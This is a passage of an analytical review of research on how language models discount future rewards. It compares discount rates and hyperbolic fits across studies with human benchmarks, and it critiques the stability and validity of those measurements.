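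Rios-Sialer and colleagues returned to the Kirby questionnaire, which let them compare models with people item by item. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, an open model twice the size of Qwen3-4B, all had a k of 0.0016, while Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025. In the original study, the human control subjects had a k of 0.013 and the heroin patients 0.025. At a k of 0.0016, $100 in 100 days is worth about $86 today, and at 0.013 it is worth about $43.

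That is a large difference in money, but it comes from only a few answers. Only two of the questionnaire's nine levels of k lie between 0.0016 and 0.013, so two perfectly consistent respondents with these scores would disagree on six of the 27 items.

The researchers also tested whether the Qwen models could play a more impatient person. By default, the prompt described a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The alternative was a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and was in treatment, like the patients in the original study. The change raised k from 0.0025 to 0.0041 in the 4B model and from 0.0016 to 0.0025 in the 8B model. In both models, k rose by a factor of about 1.6, close to the twofold difference between the human groups. But a perfectly consistent respondent could produce either increase by changing at most three answers, so the similarity to the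 human ratio could be a coincidence.

Step-by-step reasoning removed the match. The 4B model became so impatient that it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, giving possible inflation as one of its reasons. When it reasoned as the heroin user, it switched to the later reward on only three of the 27 items, even though that reward was raised to as much as twenty times the immediate one. The 8B model became more patient. As the heroin user, it chose to wait on 22 items and wrote about building better habits and staying focused on recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today.

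The reasoning did not always match the answer. In one case the 4B model wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then answered "later". In another it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount was $925, even though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money now both times.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report that reasoning raised the number of items with a flip point from eight to twelve in the 8B model but lowered it in the 4B model. They treat a missing flip point as a sign of extreme impatience, but a model also has no flip point if it waits even when waiting pays nothing. When the 8B model answered directly, 19 items had no flip point, yet its questionnaire score implies that it took the immediate money on at most 11. It therefore probably waited whatever the amount on at least eight of the 19. This makes the rise from eight to twelve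 poor evidence that reasoning made the model more or less patient, and its choices as the heroin user are better evidence.

### Less patient than which people?

The 2023 and 2026 studies found similar discount rates but drew different conclusions. GPT-4's rate of 119% a year corresponds to a k of 0.0033 over one year. This is within the range of 0.0016 to 0.0041 that Rios-Sialer and colleagues found and described as far more patient than people. Goli and Singh called GPT-4 impatient because they compared it with people who discount much less than Kirby's control subjects.

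The table converts the estimates into the present value of $100 received in 100 days, assuming that each study's discount function holds at that delay.

| Who chose | Estimate | $100 in 100 days is worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Fish and colleagues | 4.9% a year | $99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Fish and colleagues | 11.3% a year | $97 |
| GPT-3.5, Chen and colleagues | δ = 0.984 per month | $95 |
| **Danes**, cited by Goli and Singh | 25% a year | $94 |
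| Claude and Gemini, Rios-Sialer and colleagues | k = 0.0016 | $86 |
| **Americans**, Chen and colleagues | δ = 0.949 per month | $84 |
| GPT-4 in dollars, Goli and Singh | 119% a year | $81 |
| Qwen3-4B, Rios-Sialer and colleagues | k = 0.0025 | $80 |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user, Rios-Sialer and colleagues | k = 0.0041 | $71 |
| **Kirby's control subjects** | k = 0.013 | $43 |
| **Kirby's heroin patients** | k = 0.025 | $29 |

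Even without the heroin patients, the human values range from $43 to $94, so some people are more patient than GPT-4 and others are less patient. The values for Kirby's control subjects are probably so low because the questionnaire uses small sums and short delays, which people discount more steeply.

Goli and Singh's findings contradict those of Rios-Sialer and colleagues because the two studies compared models with different groups of people, but this doesn't explain every difference in the results. Goli and Singh cite discount rates of 4–30% a year for people. Against that range, GPT-4 was much less patient than people in 2023, while the newer models, which had rates of 4–11% in Fish and colleagues' study, are at least as patient.

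### Newer models or different questions?

Newer models may be more patient than older ones. Fish and colleagues' study is the best check on this, because all 16 models answered the same questions. From each company's oldest model to its newest, the discount rate fell from 6.7% to 4.9% at OpenAI and from 11.4% to 5.3% at Anthropic, but rose from 7.4% to 11.3% at Google. These changes are much smaller than the gap between GPT-4's 119% and GPT-5's 4.9%. Rates could have dropped sharply before late 2024, when the oldest of these models came out, but the study did not include the 2023 version of GPT-4.

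The improvement in reliability is clearer. Most of the models Ross and colleagues tested failed the competence test. In Fish and colleagues' test, every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80 for reliability, and newer models tended to score higher. A model that works out the return on an offer will show a discount rate near a market interest rate. Newer models could therefore seem more patient even if only their arithmetic had improved.

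The range of amounts and delays also limits what a study can find. Goli and Singh's highest offer paid 200% a year, and their estimates for GPT-4 in the made-up currency are close to that. Few of its choices show what rate would have persuaded it to wait, so these estimates depend heavily on the assumed discount function. Fish and colleagues considered only overall rates from 0% to 20%, so they could not have estimated 119% for a model like the 2023 GPT-4. Neither limit caused the difference between GPT-4 and the newer models, because GPT-4 turned down most offers that GPT-5 would have accepted, and the newer models' overall rates are well inside Fish and colleagues' range.

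Very long delays may have made the models that Ross and colleagues tested look especially impatient. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically and a model applies 5% interest, and both value $1,000 in ten years at $614. At fifty years, the person's value is $241 and the model's is only $87, because compound interest reduces the value by the same proportion each year. A hyperbola fitted to delays of up to fifty years would then give the model a higher k than the person, although they agree at ten years. The next section, on the shape of the discount curve, covers whether models do discount this way.

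The format of the questions has a larger effect than either of these. In one study, GPT-3.5 took the sooner reward almost regardless of the premium for waiting, and in another it divided its points more patiently than people did. Both studies date from 2023, so newer models cannot explain the difference. Qwen3-4B's results also depend on the format. It is about five times as patient as Kirby's control subjects by its questionnaire score, but the median k from its flip points implies that $100 in 100 days is worth only $36 to it, less than it was worth to them.

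Claude's results show a similar gap. A k of 0.0016 implies taking $54 today over $60 in 111 days, turning down a return of 41% a year. In Fish and colleagues' test, Claude models generally waited for returns above 5% to 12%. The two tests use fairly similar sums and delays, but respondents to Kirby's items state their own preference, whereas Fish and colleagues had the model choose on behalf of a user and explain its choice. Someone choosing for a user has reason to look for the financially correct answer. Reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since it lowered GPT-4's rate by only about a third. One could separate the effects of choosing for a user and explaining the choice by giving a model Kirby's items with and without each condition.

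The last possibility is that models recognise a textbook question and give the answer they associate with it. There are signs of this. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a model why it had switched at a particular row of a price list, it mentioned hyperbolic discounting. It had chosen 17 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, but chose the 20 cents when the earlier amount was 16 cents. This implies a k between 0.009 and 0.013, close to the value for Kirby's control subjects.

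This is only one answer, but it suggests that a model may imitate human impatience when it recognises the question. Recognition would then raise the 2026 questionnaire scores, so it could not explain why they are so far below the human scores. A model might instead associate these questions with the economist's advice to take any return above the market rate. It would then get the lowest k the questionnaire can give, which is a tenth of what Claude and Gemini scored.

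Recognising the questions doesn't guarantee orderly answers either. The disorderly choices in *Sparks of Rationality* were answers to questions with later rewards of $25, $55 and $85, much like Kirby's. A direct test of memorisation would keep the k of each Kirby item but use amounts and delays that have never been published. The model's score should change if it relies on memorised items and stay the same if it has a stable discount rate.

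## Whether models discount hyperbolically or favour the present

Researchers call a language model's discounting hyperbolic either because a hyperbola fits its choices better than an exponential does or because its preference reverses as the rewards come near. Only a reversal shows present bias. The evidence for hyperbolic curves is fairly good, at least for models from before 2025, but the evidence for reversals is much weaker.

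In theory, hyperbolic discounting and preference reversals should go together, because only an exponential discount function rules out reversals. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) calls the condition that rules them out stationarity and traces it to the economist Tjalling Koopmans in 1960. Researchers infer the discount function by fitting a curve to choices, usually between a sum today and a sum later, but a model can produce a hyperbolic pattern in those choices for reasons unrelated to how near the rewards are.

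### A hyperbola that fits better

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report the main experiment on the shape of the discount curve in *Utility Engineering*, which argues that language models have coherent values. They had models choose between $1,000 now and a delayed sum of between $500 and $30,000, at delays from one to 60 months. At each delay they fitted a logistic curve to the choices to find the delayed sum that the model values as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 at twelve months, the discount weight for that delay is 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to each model's weights and compared the average absolute error of the two fits.

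For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a hyperbola fitted the discount weights closely, while an exponential fitted them poorly. Across models, higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went with smaller errors for the hyperbola and larger errors for the exponential. This trend covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded the rest.

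They take the trend to imply that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". This doesn't follow, because the shape of a discount curve doesn't determine how much weight it gives to future rewards. An agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.01 per day gives a reward in five years a weight of 0.05. An agent that discounts exponentially at 5% a year gives the same reward a weight of 0.78, about fifteen times as much.

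A hyperbola gives distant rewards more weight than an exponential that agrees with it at a short delay. With k = 0.01, the hyperbola's weight at 30 days is 0.77, and an exponential through the same point falls to about a ten-millionth at 60 months. This difference between the formulas doesn't show that larger models give future rewards more weight than smaller ones. Showing that would require comparing the models' weights at 60 months, whereas the reported trend is in the fitting error.

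The range of offers could also affect the shape of the estimated discount curve. No delayed sum exceeded 30 times the immediate one, so the experiment cannot measure a weight below 1/30. An exponential agent that keeps 90% of value per month falls below this weight from the 33rd month and should refuse every offer with that delay or longer. If the logistic fit then places the agent's indifference point near the top of the range, the estimated curve flattens while the true one keeps falling, which favours the hyperbolic model.

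### When a better fit means a more flexible formula

A formula can also fit better because it could have fitted almost anything. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, measures this flexibility directly. Each formula gets a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = −log P(observed data) + log Σ P(possible data)

Each probability uses the parameter values that best fit the data it describes. The first term is small if the formula fits the observed answers well. The second adds up how well the formula could have fitted every set of answers the experiment might have produced, so it penalises a formula that would have fitted any of them.

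Counting parameters is a poor substitute for this penalty. Cueva compares two formulas for choices between gambles. Each has two parameters, but their penalties are 1.88 and 5.12. When the less flexible formula generated the data, two standard criteria that count parameters selected it only 48% of the time, while Cueva's score selected it 99% of the time.

Cueva compares a two-parameter version of hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience can only fall with delay, with constant sensitivity, in which it can fall or rise. In data from a 2010 experiment on people, impatience fell with delay. Constant sensitivity fitted the data slightly better and ranked higher on the standard criteria, but the hyperbolic formula ranked higher on Cueva's score because the difference in fit was too small to offset constant sensitivity's extra flexibility.

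Mazeika and colleagues' measure of error doesn't penalise flexibility. In their usual forms, the exponential and the hyperbola have one parameter each, so an extra parameter doesn't explain why the hyperbola fit better. The two may still differ in flexibility over the delays and amounts used, and researchers could calculate that difference before asking a model any questions.

The problem is more serious for the β-δ formula. It includes the exponential as the case β = 1, so it can never fit worse. *Artificial Finance* (2025) shows how little it can take to get a value of β for a language model. The method uses two answers, the sum X in one year and the sum Y in ten years that are each worth $100 today. Two answers determine two unknowns exactly:

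δ = (X / Y)^(1/9) and β = 100 / (δ × X)

Suppose a model is asked what amounts in one year and in ten years would be worth the same as $100 today, and it requires a 20% annual return. With compound interest, it should answer $120 and $619, which gives δ = 0.83 and β = 1. If it mistakenly uses simple interest, it answers $120 and $300, which gives δ = 0.90 and β = 0.92, so the arithmetic error looks like present bias. An agent that always uses simple interest discounts exactly hyperbolically, with k = 0.2 per year, because $100 grows to 100 × (1 + 0.2 × D) after D years.

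In both cases the product β × δ is 0.83, because the one-year answer fixes it. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) similarly finds that researchers can use data on people's repeated decisions to estimate the product precisely but each factor only roughly, because β and δ affect the choices in nearly the same way.

### Moving both rewards into the future

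A more direct test keeps the two rewards and the delay between them fixed and changes only how far away both are. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran this test on 20 models as one of 30 tests for human biases. Each choice put the model in the role of a manager in a business setting. One version offered a smaller reward immediately or a larger one later, and the other added the same long delay to both. They built 1,000 such pairs of questions from 200 management scenarios and let the models reason before answering.

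The models answered on a seven-point scale. The score for each pair is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, and it is positive if the model leaned more towards waiting when both rewards were distant. The average score was 0.24. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 scored highest, at 0.80, and GPT-4o scored 0.22. Size made no clear difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.11 with 8 billion parameters, 0.41 with 70 billion and 0.38 with 405 billion. OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.39, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4o mini.

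These scores measure how far a model's preference shifts, not how often it reverses. If higher numbers on the scale favour the later reward, a model that moves from 5 to 7 scores 2/7, or 0.29, even though it favoured waiting both times. An average of 0.24 could therefore come from some full reversals or from many small changes in how strongly a model prefers to wait. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a program that answered at random averaged zero too. The smallest Llama model scored 0.00, but it failed to choose an option in a third of cases across all 30 tests, so its score is not a sign of time consistency.

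GPT-4o was tested in both experiments. Its discount curve was closely hyperbolic, yet its score on this test was slightly below average. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but these results are a reason not to infer the strength of present bias from the curve.

Most newer studies cannot settle the matter because their sooner reward is always immediate. This is true of Fish and colleagues' study and of the Kirby questionnaire that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used. *Sparks of Rationality*, from January 2026, included some choices between sums such as $20 and $25 paid two weeks apart, with the first payment today, in two weeks or in four weeks. However, its analysis predicts the chance of waiting from the premium and the gap between the payments, and leaves out the delay before the first payment. It therefore treats all three versions as the same question, and a reversal of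 preference between them would not show in the results.

Even the pooled results are hard to fit with a discount curve, because most of the models gave the disorderly answers described earlier. They were open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it required a *smaller* premium for a longer wait. No discount function that falls with delay can describe this, whether exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic.

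Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required larger premiums for longer delays, with or without reasoning, although reasoning changed their size. This doesn't show that it discounts hyperbolically, because the fitted model sets the premium at which the agent is indifferent to a fixed amount plus a constant times the delay. Without the fixed amount, that formula gives a hyperbolic discount function, so the analysis assumes the shape and doesn't test it against an exponential.

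The disorder may be limited to small models. At a delay of one year in Fish and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet switched from the immediate sum to the later one more sharply than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. It makes sense to ask what shape the discount curve has for models like these.

### Reversals without present bias

If a model reverses its choice, there are at least two explanations besides present bias. One is that its discount factor varies. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) describes an agent whose discount factor for the coming period is sometimes 0.4 and sometimes 0.9. If both are equally likely, the agent expects an average of 0.65 for later periods. Offered a choice between $100 in the distant future and $160 one period after that, it prefers the $160, because 0.65 × $160 is $104. When the $100 becomes immediate, the agent takes it if its discount factor is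 0.4 and waits for the $160 if it is 0.9.

With $120 instead of $160, the same agent can switch the other way. It prefers the $100 while both rewards are distant, since 0.65 × 120 is $78, but waits for the $120 if its discount factor is 0.9 when the $100 becomes available. Present bias only produces switches towards the immediate reward. Because a model's answers vary between samples, a single pair of conflicting answers is weak evidence. Researchers need to repeat both questions at several premiums and count the switches in each direction.

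The other explanation is a fixed cost of waiting, such as the bother of tracking a payment. A cost of about $1.30 would account for Gemini 3 Pro Preview's high one-month rate, but so would a β of 0.987. Moving both payments into the future doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because the agent then has to track a payment whichever it chooses, so the cost cancels out just as β does. Larger sums would distinguish them. For $10,000 instead of $100, the premium should be about $76 if the cost is fixed and about $209 if β is the cause.

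### Imitation, rough calculation or preference

If a model's choices follow a hyperbola, the model might have picked up the pattern from human text, it might be making errors in a hard calculation, or it might have a preference with that shape.

Some direct evidence of imitation comes from Mazyaki and colleagues, who asked a model how it had arrived at its switching point. It replied that at this point "many people would begin to favor the delayed, larger reward". Such explanations may not reflect what caused the answer, but this one fits the task a language model first learns, which is to predict what people write. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3-4B's choice of $31 today over $620 in a week. They think the model applied memorised rules of thumb about liquidity and inflation where those rules made no sense. The result shows extreme impatience, but it does not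 establish the "effectively infinite" present bias they report, because every question offered the smaller sum today.

Imitation would also explain why hyperbolic curves fit larger models' choices better, since larger models reproduce human patterns more accurately. If imitation is the cause, the hyperbolic pattern should be strongest in questions that resemble published experiments and weaker when the wording and amounts are unfamiliar.

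The case for rough calculation comes from research on people. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) compared ordinary choices over time with "atemporal mirrors", in which nothing is delayed. In a mirror, a subject values $50 that shrinks by 4% twelve times and is paid immediately, instead of $50 paid in twelve months. The correct answer is 50 × 0.96^12, or $30.64, and any other answer can only cost the subject money.

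People's valuations of the mirrors were still hyperbolic, too low after a few rounds of shrinking and too high after many. The implied annual rate of impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year with real delays, and by 4.8 points, 86% as much, in the mirrors, where time preference could play no part. When Enke and colleagues fitted the β-δ formula to the mirrors, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also a β of 0.85, which most researchers would read as clear present bias.

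Two more results support this explanation. In answers that people gave with full confidence and repeated when asked again, impatience fell only about a tenth as much as in the rest. When the experimenters wrote amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, such as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for $40, and set a time limit, choices became more hyperbolic.

Delaying both payments by four or six months, however, lowered annual impatience by three to four percentage points for real delays but raised it by almost four points in the mirrors. The effect was also no larger in people who were unsure of their answers. Calculation errors therefore explain most of the hyperbolic shape but not the present bias measured here, which was much smaller than estimates from the fitted curves.

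Language models may make similar errors. Mazeika and colleagues' standard prompt asked for only the letter of the chosen option, so a model had no room to work out compound interest over 60 months. The trend with size is harder to explain by calculation errors. If larger models calculate better, their curves should come closer to an exponential, unless they apply a simple rule such as simple interest more consistently. Calculation errors also cannot explain Qwen3-4B's choice of $31 over $620 a week later, because comparing those options needs no calculation.

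An agent may also sometimes fail to look ahead at all. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates discounting from limited planning, noting that an agent may consider only the next step in some decisions and longer-term consequences in others, which a fixed discount factor cannot capture. If an agent ignores the future in 30% of its decisions and doesn't discount at all in the other 70%, its average weight on every later reward is 0.7, as if it had β = 0.7 and δ = 1. The remedy would be to make the agent plan in more of its decisions rather than to make it more patient.

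The third explanation is that the model really does weight outcomes in this way, whatever it may or may not experience. Its choices should then stay hyperbolic when it has a calculator and when the wording changes, but not in a mirror, where there is no delay to discount. The predictions differ most in four tests:

| Change to the experiment | Imitation of people | Rough calculation | Present-biased preference |
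|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the delay with repeated shrinking | Hyperbola weakens, unless the model also copies human errors | Hyperbola remains | Hyperbola disappears |
| Provide a calculator | Little change | Choices move towards an exponential | Little change |
| Use unfamiliar wording and amounts | Hyperbola weakens | Little change if the arithmetic is as hard | Little change |
| Move both rewards into the future | Reversals, mainly in familiar questions | No systematic reversals towards the immediate reward | Reversals in familiar and unfamiliar questions |

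The last test cannot establish a present-biased preference by itself, because uncertainty about the risk of waiting can produce the same answers when all the questions are asked on one day. An experimenter can simulate a second round of questions by continuing the conversation and telling the model that sixty days have passed and the offer still stands. A present-biased model should now take the smaller sum, while a patient model that was worried about the risk should wait as planned.

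## How stable the measured preference is

A fitted discount rate summarises one set of answers. To count as a preference, it should stay the same when irrelevant details change, agree with other tests of patience and predict what the model does outside the test. Suppose the invoice agent's answers to a questionnaire imply a k of 0.001 per day, so that it values $120 in ten days at about $119 today. That number is useless if the agent takes $100 now whenever that option is listed first, or if it chooses to wait in every questionnaire but settles immediately with real customers.

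Some changes should affect the answer, so an agent should take the $100 if the firm is about to miss payroll. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates stability from consistency. A model is stable if its choices stay the same under changes that don't alter the task, such as a new wording. It is consistent if its choices also stay the same under larger changes, such as higher stakes or a different beneficiary. Stability is nearly always desirable, whereas consistency may not be, but an inconsistent model's behaviour is hard to predict from a test.

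### Stability that comes from arithmetic

Mikaelson and colleagues studied risk rather than delay, but they tested stability more thoroughly than any of the discounting studies above. Models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens, 50 times at each amount. The researchers varied the order of the options and the answer format. They also reworded the prompt in 37 ways without changing its content, and wrote 31 other versions that each added a sentence that shouldn't affect the choice.

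For Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, the sure amount worth as much as the gamble hardly moved. For Claude Opus 5 it moved by up to 1.5 tokens, depending on whether the model saw all the amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure spread, so a higher number means less stability.)

Older OpenAI models were less stable, and their answers were further from the gamble's expected value of ten tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both differences arise because newer models calculate the expected value, which gives the same result however the question is worded. In support of this, early models came closer to the expected value when they could reason first or see all the amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

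This kind of stability may not extend beyond the questions that the calculation fits. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly stable on the token question and risk-neutral when a gamble was worth $10 on average. When the average was $10 million, it gave up about 8% of that amount to avoid the risk.

The same may be true of patience. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus probably compare each offer with a market return. Models that do this should choose consistently between two sums of money paid at different dates, but we can learn little from those choices about whether an agent will spend an hour on checks now to save a day next month.

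### A deadline that only one payment can meet

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models choose sensibly between earlier and later rewards when there is a right answer. Every prompt offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon, between one month and 50 years, and told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit for that horizon. The researchers combined ten versions of the horizon (including none), three larger sums, two orders, two label styles and eight framings, such as deciding alone or as a committee, into 960 prompts and gave them all to each of 30 models.

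If the horizon is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time. The later payment is worth nothing by the deadline, whatever its size, so the agent's patience doesn't matter. A model's coherence score is the share of these 288 prompts on which it chose the $20,000. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose the ten-year payment.

| Horizon | Right choice | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
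|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Depends on patience | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 1 year | $20,000 | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | $20,000 | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | $20,000 | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | Later payment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | Later payment | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| 50 years | Later payment | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without a reasoning phase, chose the undeliverable payment about half the time because it nearly always took whichever option came first. The size of the later payment made almost no difference. The model chose the same payment in both orders in at most 6% of pairs, and in none at two years, whereas random guessing would have done so in about half.

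The original Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, did worse. It chose the ten-year payment more often as the deadline lengthened, up to 92% of the time at five years. The longer deadline may have prompted it to favour later payments regardless of whether the money would arrive by then.

The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and OpenAI's o3 scored between 95% and 100%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models achieved these scores by simply taking the short-term option whenever the horizon was under ten years. At 20 and 50 years, where both payments arrive and the later one is much larger, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to choose based on the order of the options, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not.

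The sharp switch at ten years is weak evidence for such a rule, because a model that compared the dates correctly would switch at the same point. The failures of Haiku and Sonnet at longer horizons are better evidence. The test can't show whether Opus 4.7 uses the rule or compares dates, because the payment dates never change. A test with payments in two and four years and a five-year deadline could, because a model using the ten-year rule would pick the smaller sum and a model comparing dates would pick the larger.

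Only the prompts without a horizon measure time preference, and the models rank differently on them. Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment in 94% of these prompts when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first, so its 55% average reflects a habit of picking the second option rather than moderate patience. Haiku 4.5 showed a similar order effect, at 100% and 23%. The small Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the later payment at least 92% of the time in either order, even though it can't handle the one- to five-year deadlines that Sonnet handles perfectly. A high coherence score therefore shows that a model can use a constraint, but not that it has a stable preference.

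The results also fit poorly with other tests. Without a horizon, GPT-5.4 always waited for $300,000 or $500,000, but it waited for $100,000 in only 20 of 32 prompts. Waiting for the $100,000 returns 18.5% a year, almost four times the rate at which GPT-5 was willing to wait in *EconEvals*. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the models are different versions and an investment may seem riskier than a promised payment. Qwen3-4B's inconsistency is harder to explain this way, because its questionnaire score and flip points disagreed on the same 27 Kirby items.

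### Telling a model to be patient

A user who asks for long-term advice should get a different answer from one who needs money today. Mazyaki and colleagues measured how far such instructions move a model. Their price list offered 20 cents in four weeks or a sum in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13. They told 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, and defined the manipulability of time orientation as

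M = average δ when future-oriented − average δ when present-oriented

The list only allows a δ between 0.62 and 0.95, so M cannot exceed 0.33.

DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, both reasoning models, came close to this maximum. The other ten did not, and some, including GPT-4o, discounted *more* when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma scored low because they gave the same answer in every trial, which made them stable but unresponsive to the user. The low scores of GPT-4o and the smaller Llama 3.1 model reflect noise, since their answers were scattered.

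The scale is also narrow. Its top value, 0.95, appears to be 19 cents divided by 20, the discount factor for the three weeks between the payments. Compounded over a year, that is a discount rate of 143%. The list wouldn't distinguish a model with that rate from one with a rate of 5%, because both would fall at its patient end.

The two reasoning models also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a national disaster. When told to act as an AI assistant, they tended to favour the future. No model answered differently depending on whether the user lived in Iran, the United States or Europe, and the models treated men and women almost the same. Mazyaki and colleagues count this as a failure to personalise, but it may not be one, since country and gender are poor guides to a person's patience.

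They also conclude that models adapt less naturally than people do. They describe a comparison with human decision-makers but report no sample size or human results, so their data only show how the models differ from one another.

Instructions had limited effects on older models in other experiments too. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) told twelve models from 2024 or earlier to think like a rational investor, which made their answers to classic experiments only modestly more rational.

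Even a perfect manipulability score would not reveal a model's preference, because the score measures skill at following instructions. A model with an M of 0.33 could have a default anywhere on the list. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, point out that studies have typically told models how to act, which makes it hard to separate a preference from this skill. They look instead at behaviour such as donation advice and refusals. A model's default may also not carry over to another role. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* says that models can adopt personas with "radically different preferences". Personas and framing also affect how agents search for jobs, as the next section discusses.

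### Answers from the literature

Some models recognise the experiment. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model how it had chosen its switching point, it called the task a classic experiment, cited David Laibson's work and said it had estimated what a typical person would do. Gemini also identified the task as a time preference experiment and said its choice was only an example to illustrate the economics. If these explanations are right, the experiment measured the models' beliefs about human patience rather than how they would choose for themselves or for a user.

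The explanations may be wrong, though. The reason DeepSeek gave for switching at 14 cents was that 20 cents is about 30% more, but it is 43% more. When given the list again, it switched at 16 cents. This raises the implied δ over three weeks from 0.70 to 0.80, a change of almost a third of the list's range. DeepSeek's explanation for the different answers was that both were plausible for a person and that it had no stable internal state.

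A model's answers can also be very stable because it recognises the test. If it recalled the same textbook answer every time, rewording the question wouldn't change its answer, which might also agree with its answers on other well-known tests. The best way to detect this is to check how the model behaves in situations that don't look like experiments.

### Stated preferences and behaviour

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes a model's stated preference, the principle it claims to follow, from its revealed preference, the principle that governs its choices in specific situations. Questions about imaginary money fall between the two, because the model makes a choice but nothing happens as a result.

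A model can give orderly answers to such questions without acting on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. A ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted 94% of the others, so the preferences were very coherent. But outcomes that the models ranked highly failed to work as incentives in the study. A discount function could likewise fit every answer in a questionnaire without influencing what an agent does.

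*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* found a similar mismatch between dedicated preference tests and games. Models appeared to care more about others and the environment in the tests, but favoured their own payoff in the games. However, their choices in one game helped predict their choices in another, which suggests estimating an agent's patience from earlier tasks rather than a questionnaire.

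Part of the gap may come from the method. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) criticises the heavy use of questions that force a choice between two options. A model with no preference still has to pick one, and the researcher records that choice as a preference. This matters for price lists because, in Mazyaki and colleagues' study, Gemini and Qwen models often replied that they couldn't choose or had no preferences.

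A model's stated preference and its choice can also differ because of its beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model how probable the possible outcomes are and what it would choose, then look for the preferences that best explain its choices given those probabilities. This would help distinguish impatience from fear of non-payment. Suppose the invoice agent is indifferent between $100 now and $120 in ten days, which implies a daily δ of 0.982. If it also gives the later payment a 90% chance of arriving, the expected amount is $108 and δ rises to 0.992, so more than half of the apparent impatience was doubt that the customer would pay. The correction depends on the stated probability, which may be unreliable.

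### The test that time preference still needs

The best template for such a study comes from research on risk. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) compared three kinds of test on 54 models and 547 people. Surveys asked how likely the respondent would be to do things like take a skydiving class. Lotteries offered a gamble or a sure payment. The third test used real dilemmas that people had written, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career. For these dilemmas, the researchers measured how risky a model's advice was and whether the model preferred riskier or safer advice written by others.

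The researchers first removed models that made too many errors on basic questions about risk or whose answers were too erratic, which left 29. Among these, the surveys predicted both the advice the models gave and the advice they preferred, while the lotteries predicted neither. In people, the survey predicted which advice they preferred but not how risky their own written advice was.

Survey scores accounted for 28% of the variation in models' advice preferences, compared with 2% for people. This relationship also held loosely for five newer models outside the original analysis. But the 29 models come from only six companies, and models from the same company tend to score alike, so they amount to fewer than 29 independent cases. The riskiness scores also depend on a judge model, which matched people's labels exactly in 66% of cases, compared with 39% for random labels.

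The lotteries may have failed because models treated them as arithmetic. With prizes of $10, many chose the higher expected value, so their choices didn't distinguish them. With larger prizes, the models' choices differed but still didn't predict their advice. Claude Opus 5, for example, was fairly willing to go whitewater rafting but took a certain $30,000 over a 1% chance of $10 million.

Questions about money now or later resemble the lotteries more than the surveys, because a model can often answer them by calculating a return. If patience generalises the way risk preference does, most of the discount rates measured so far would be poor predictors of the advice models give. This is an inference from risk preference, and a study of patience could find otherwise.

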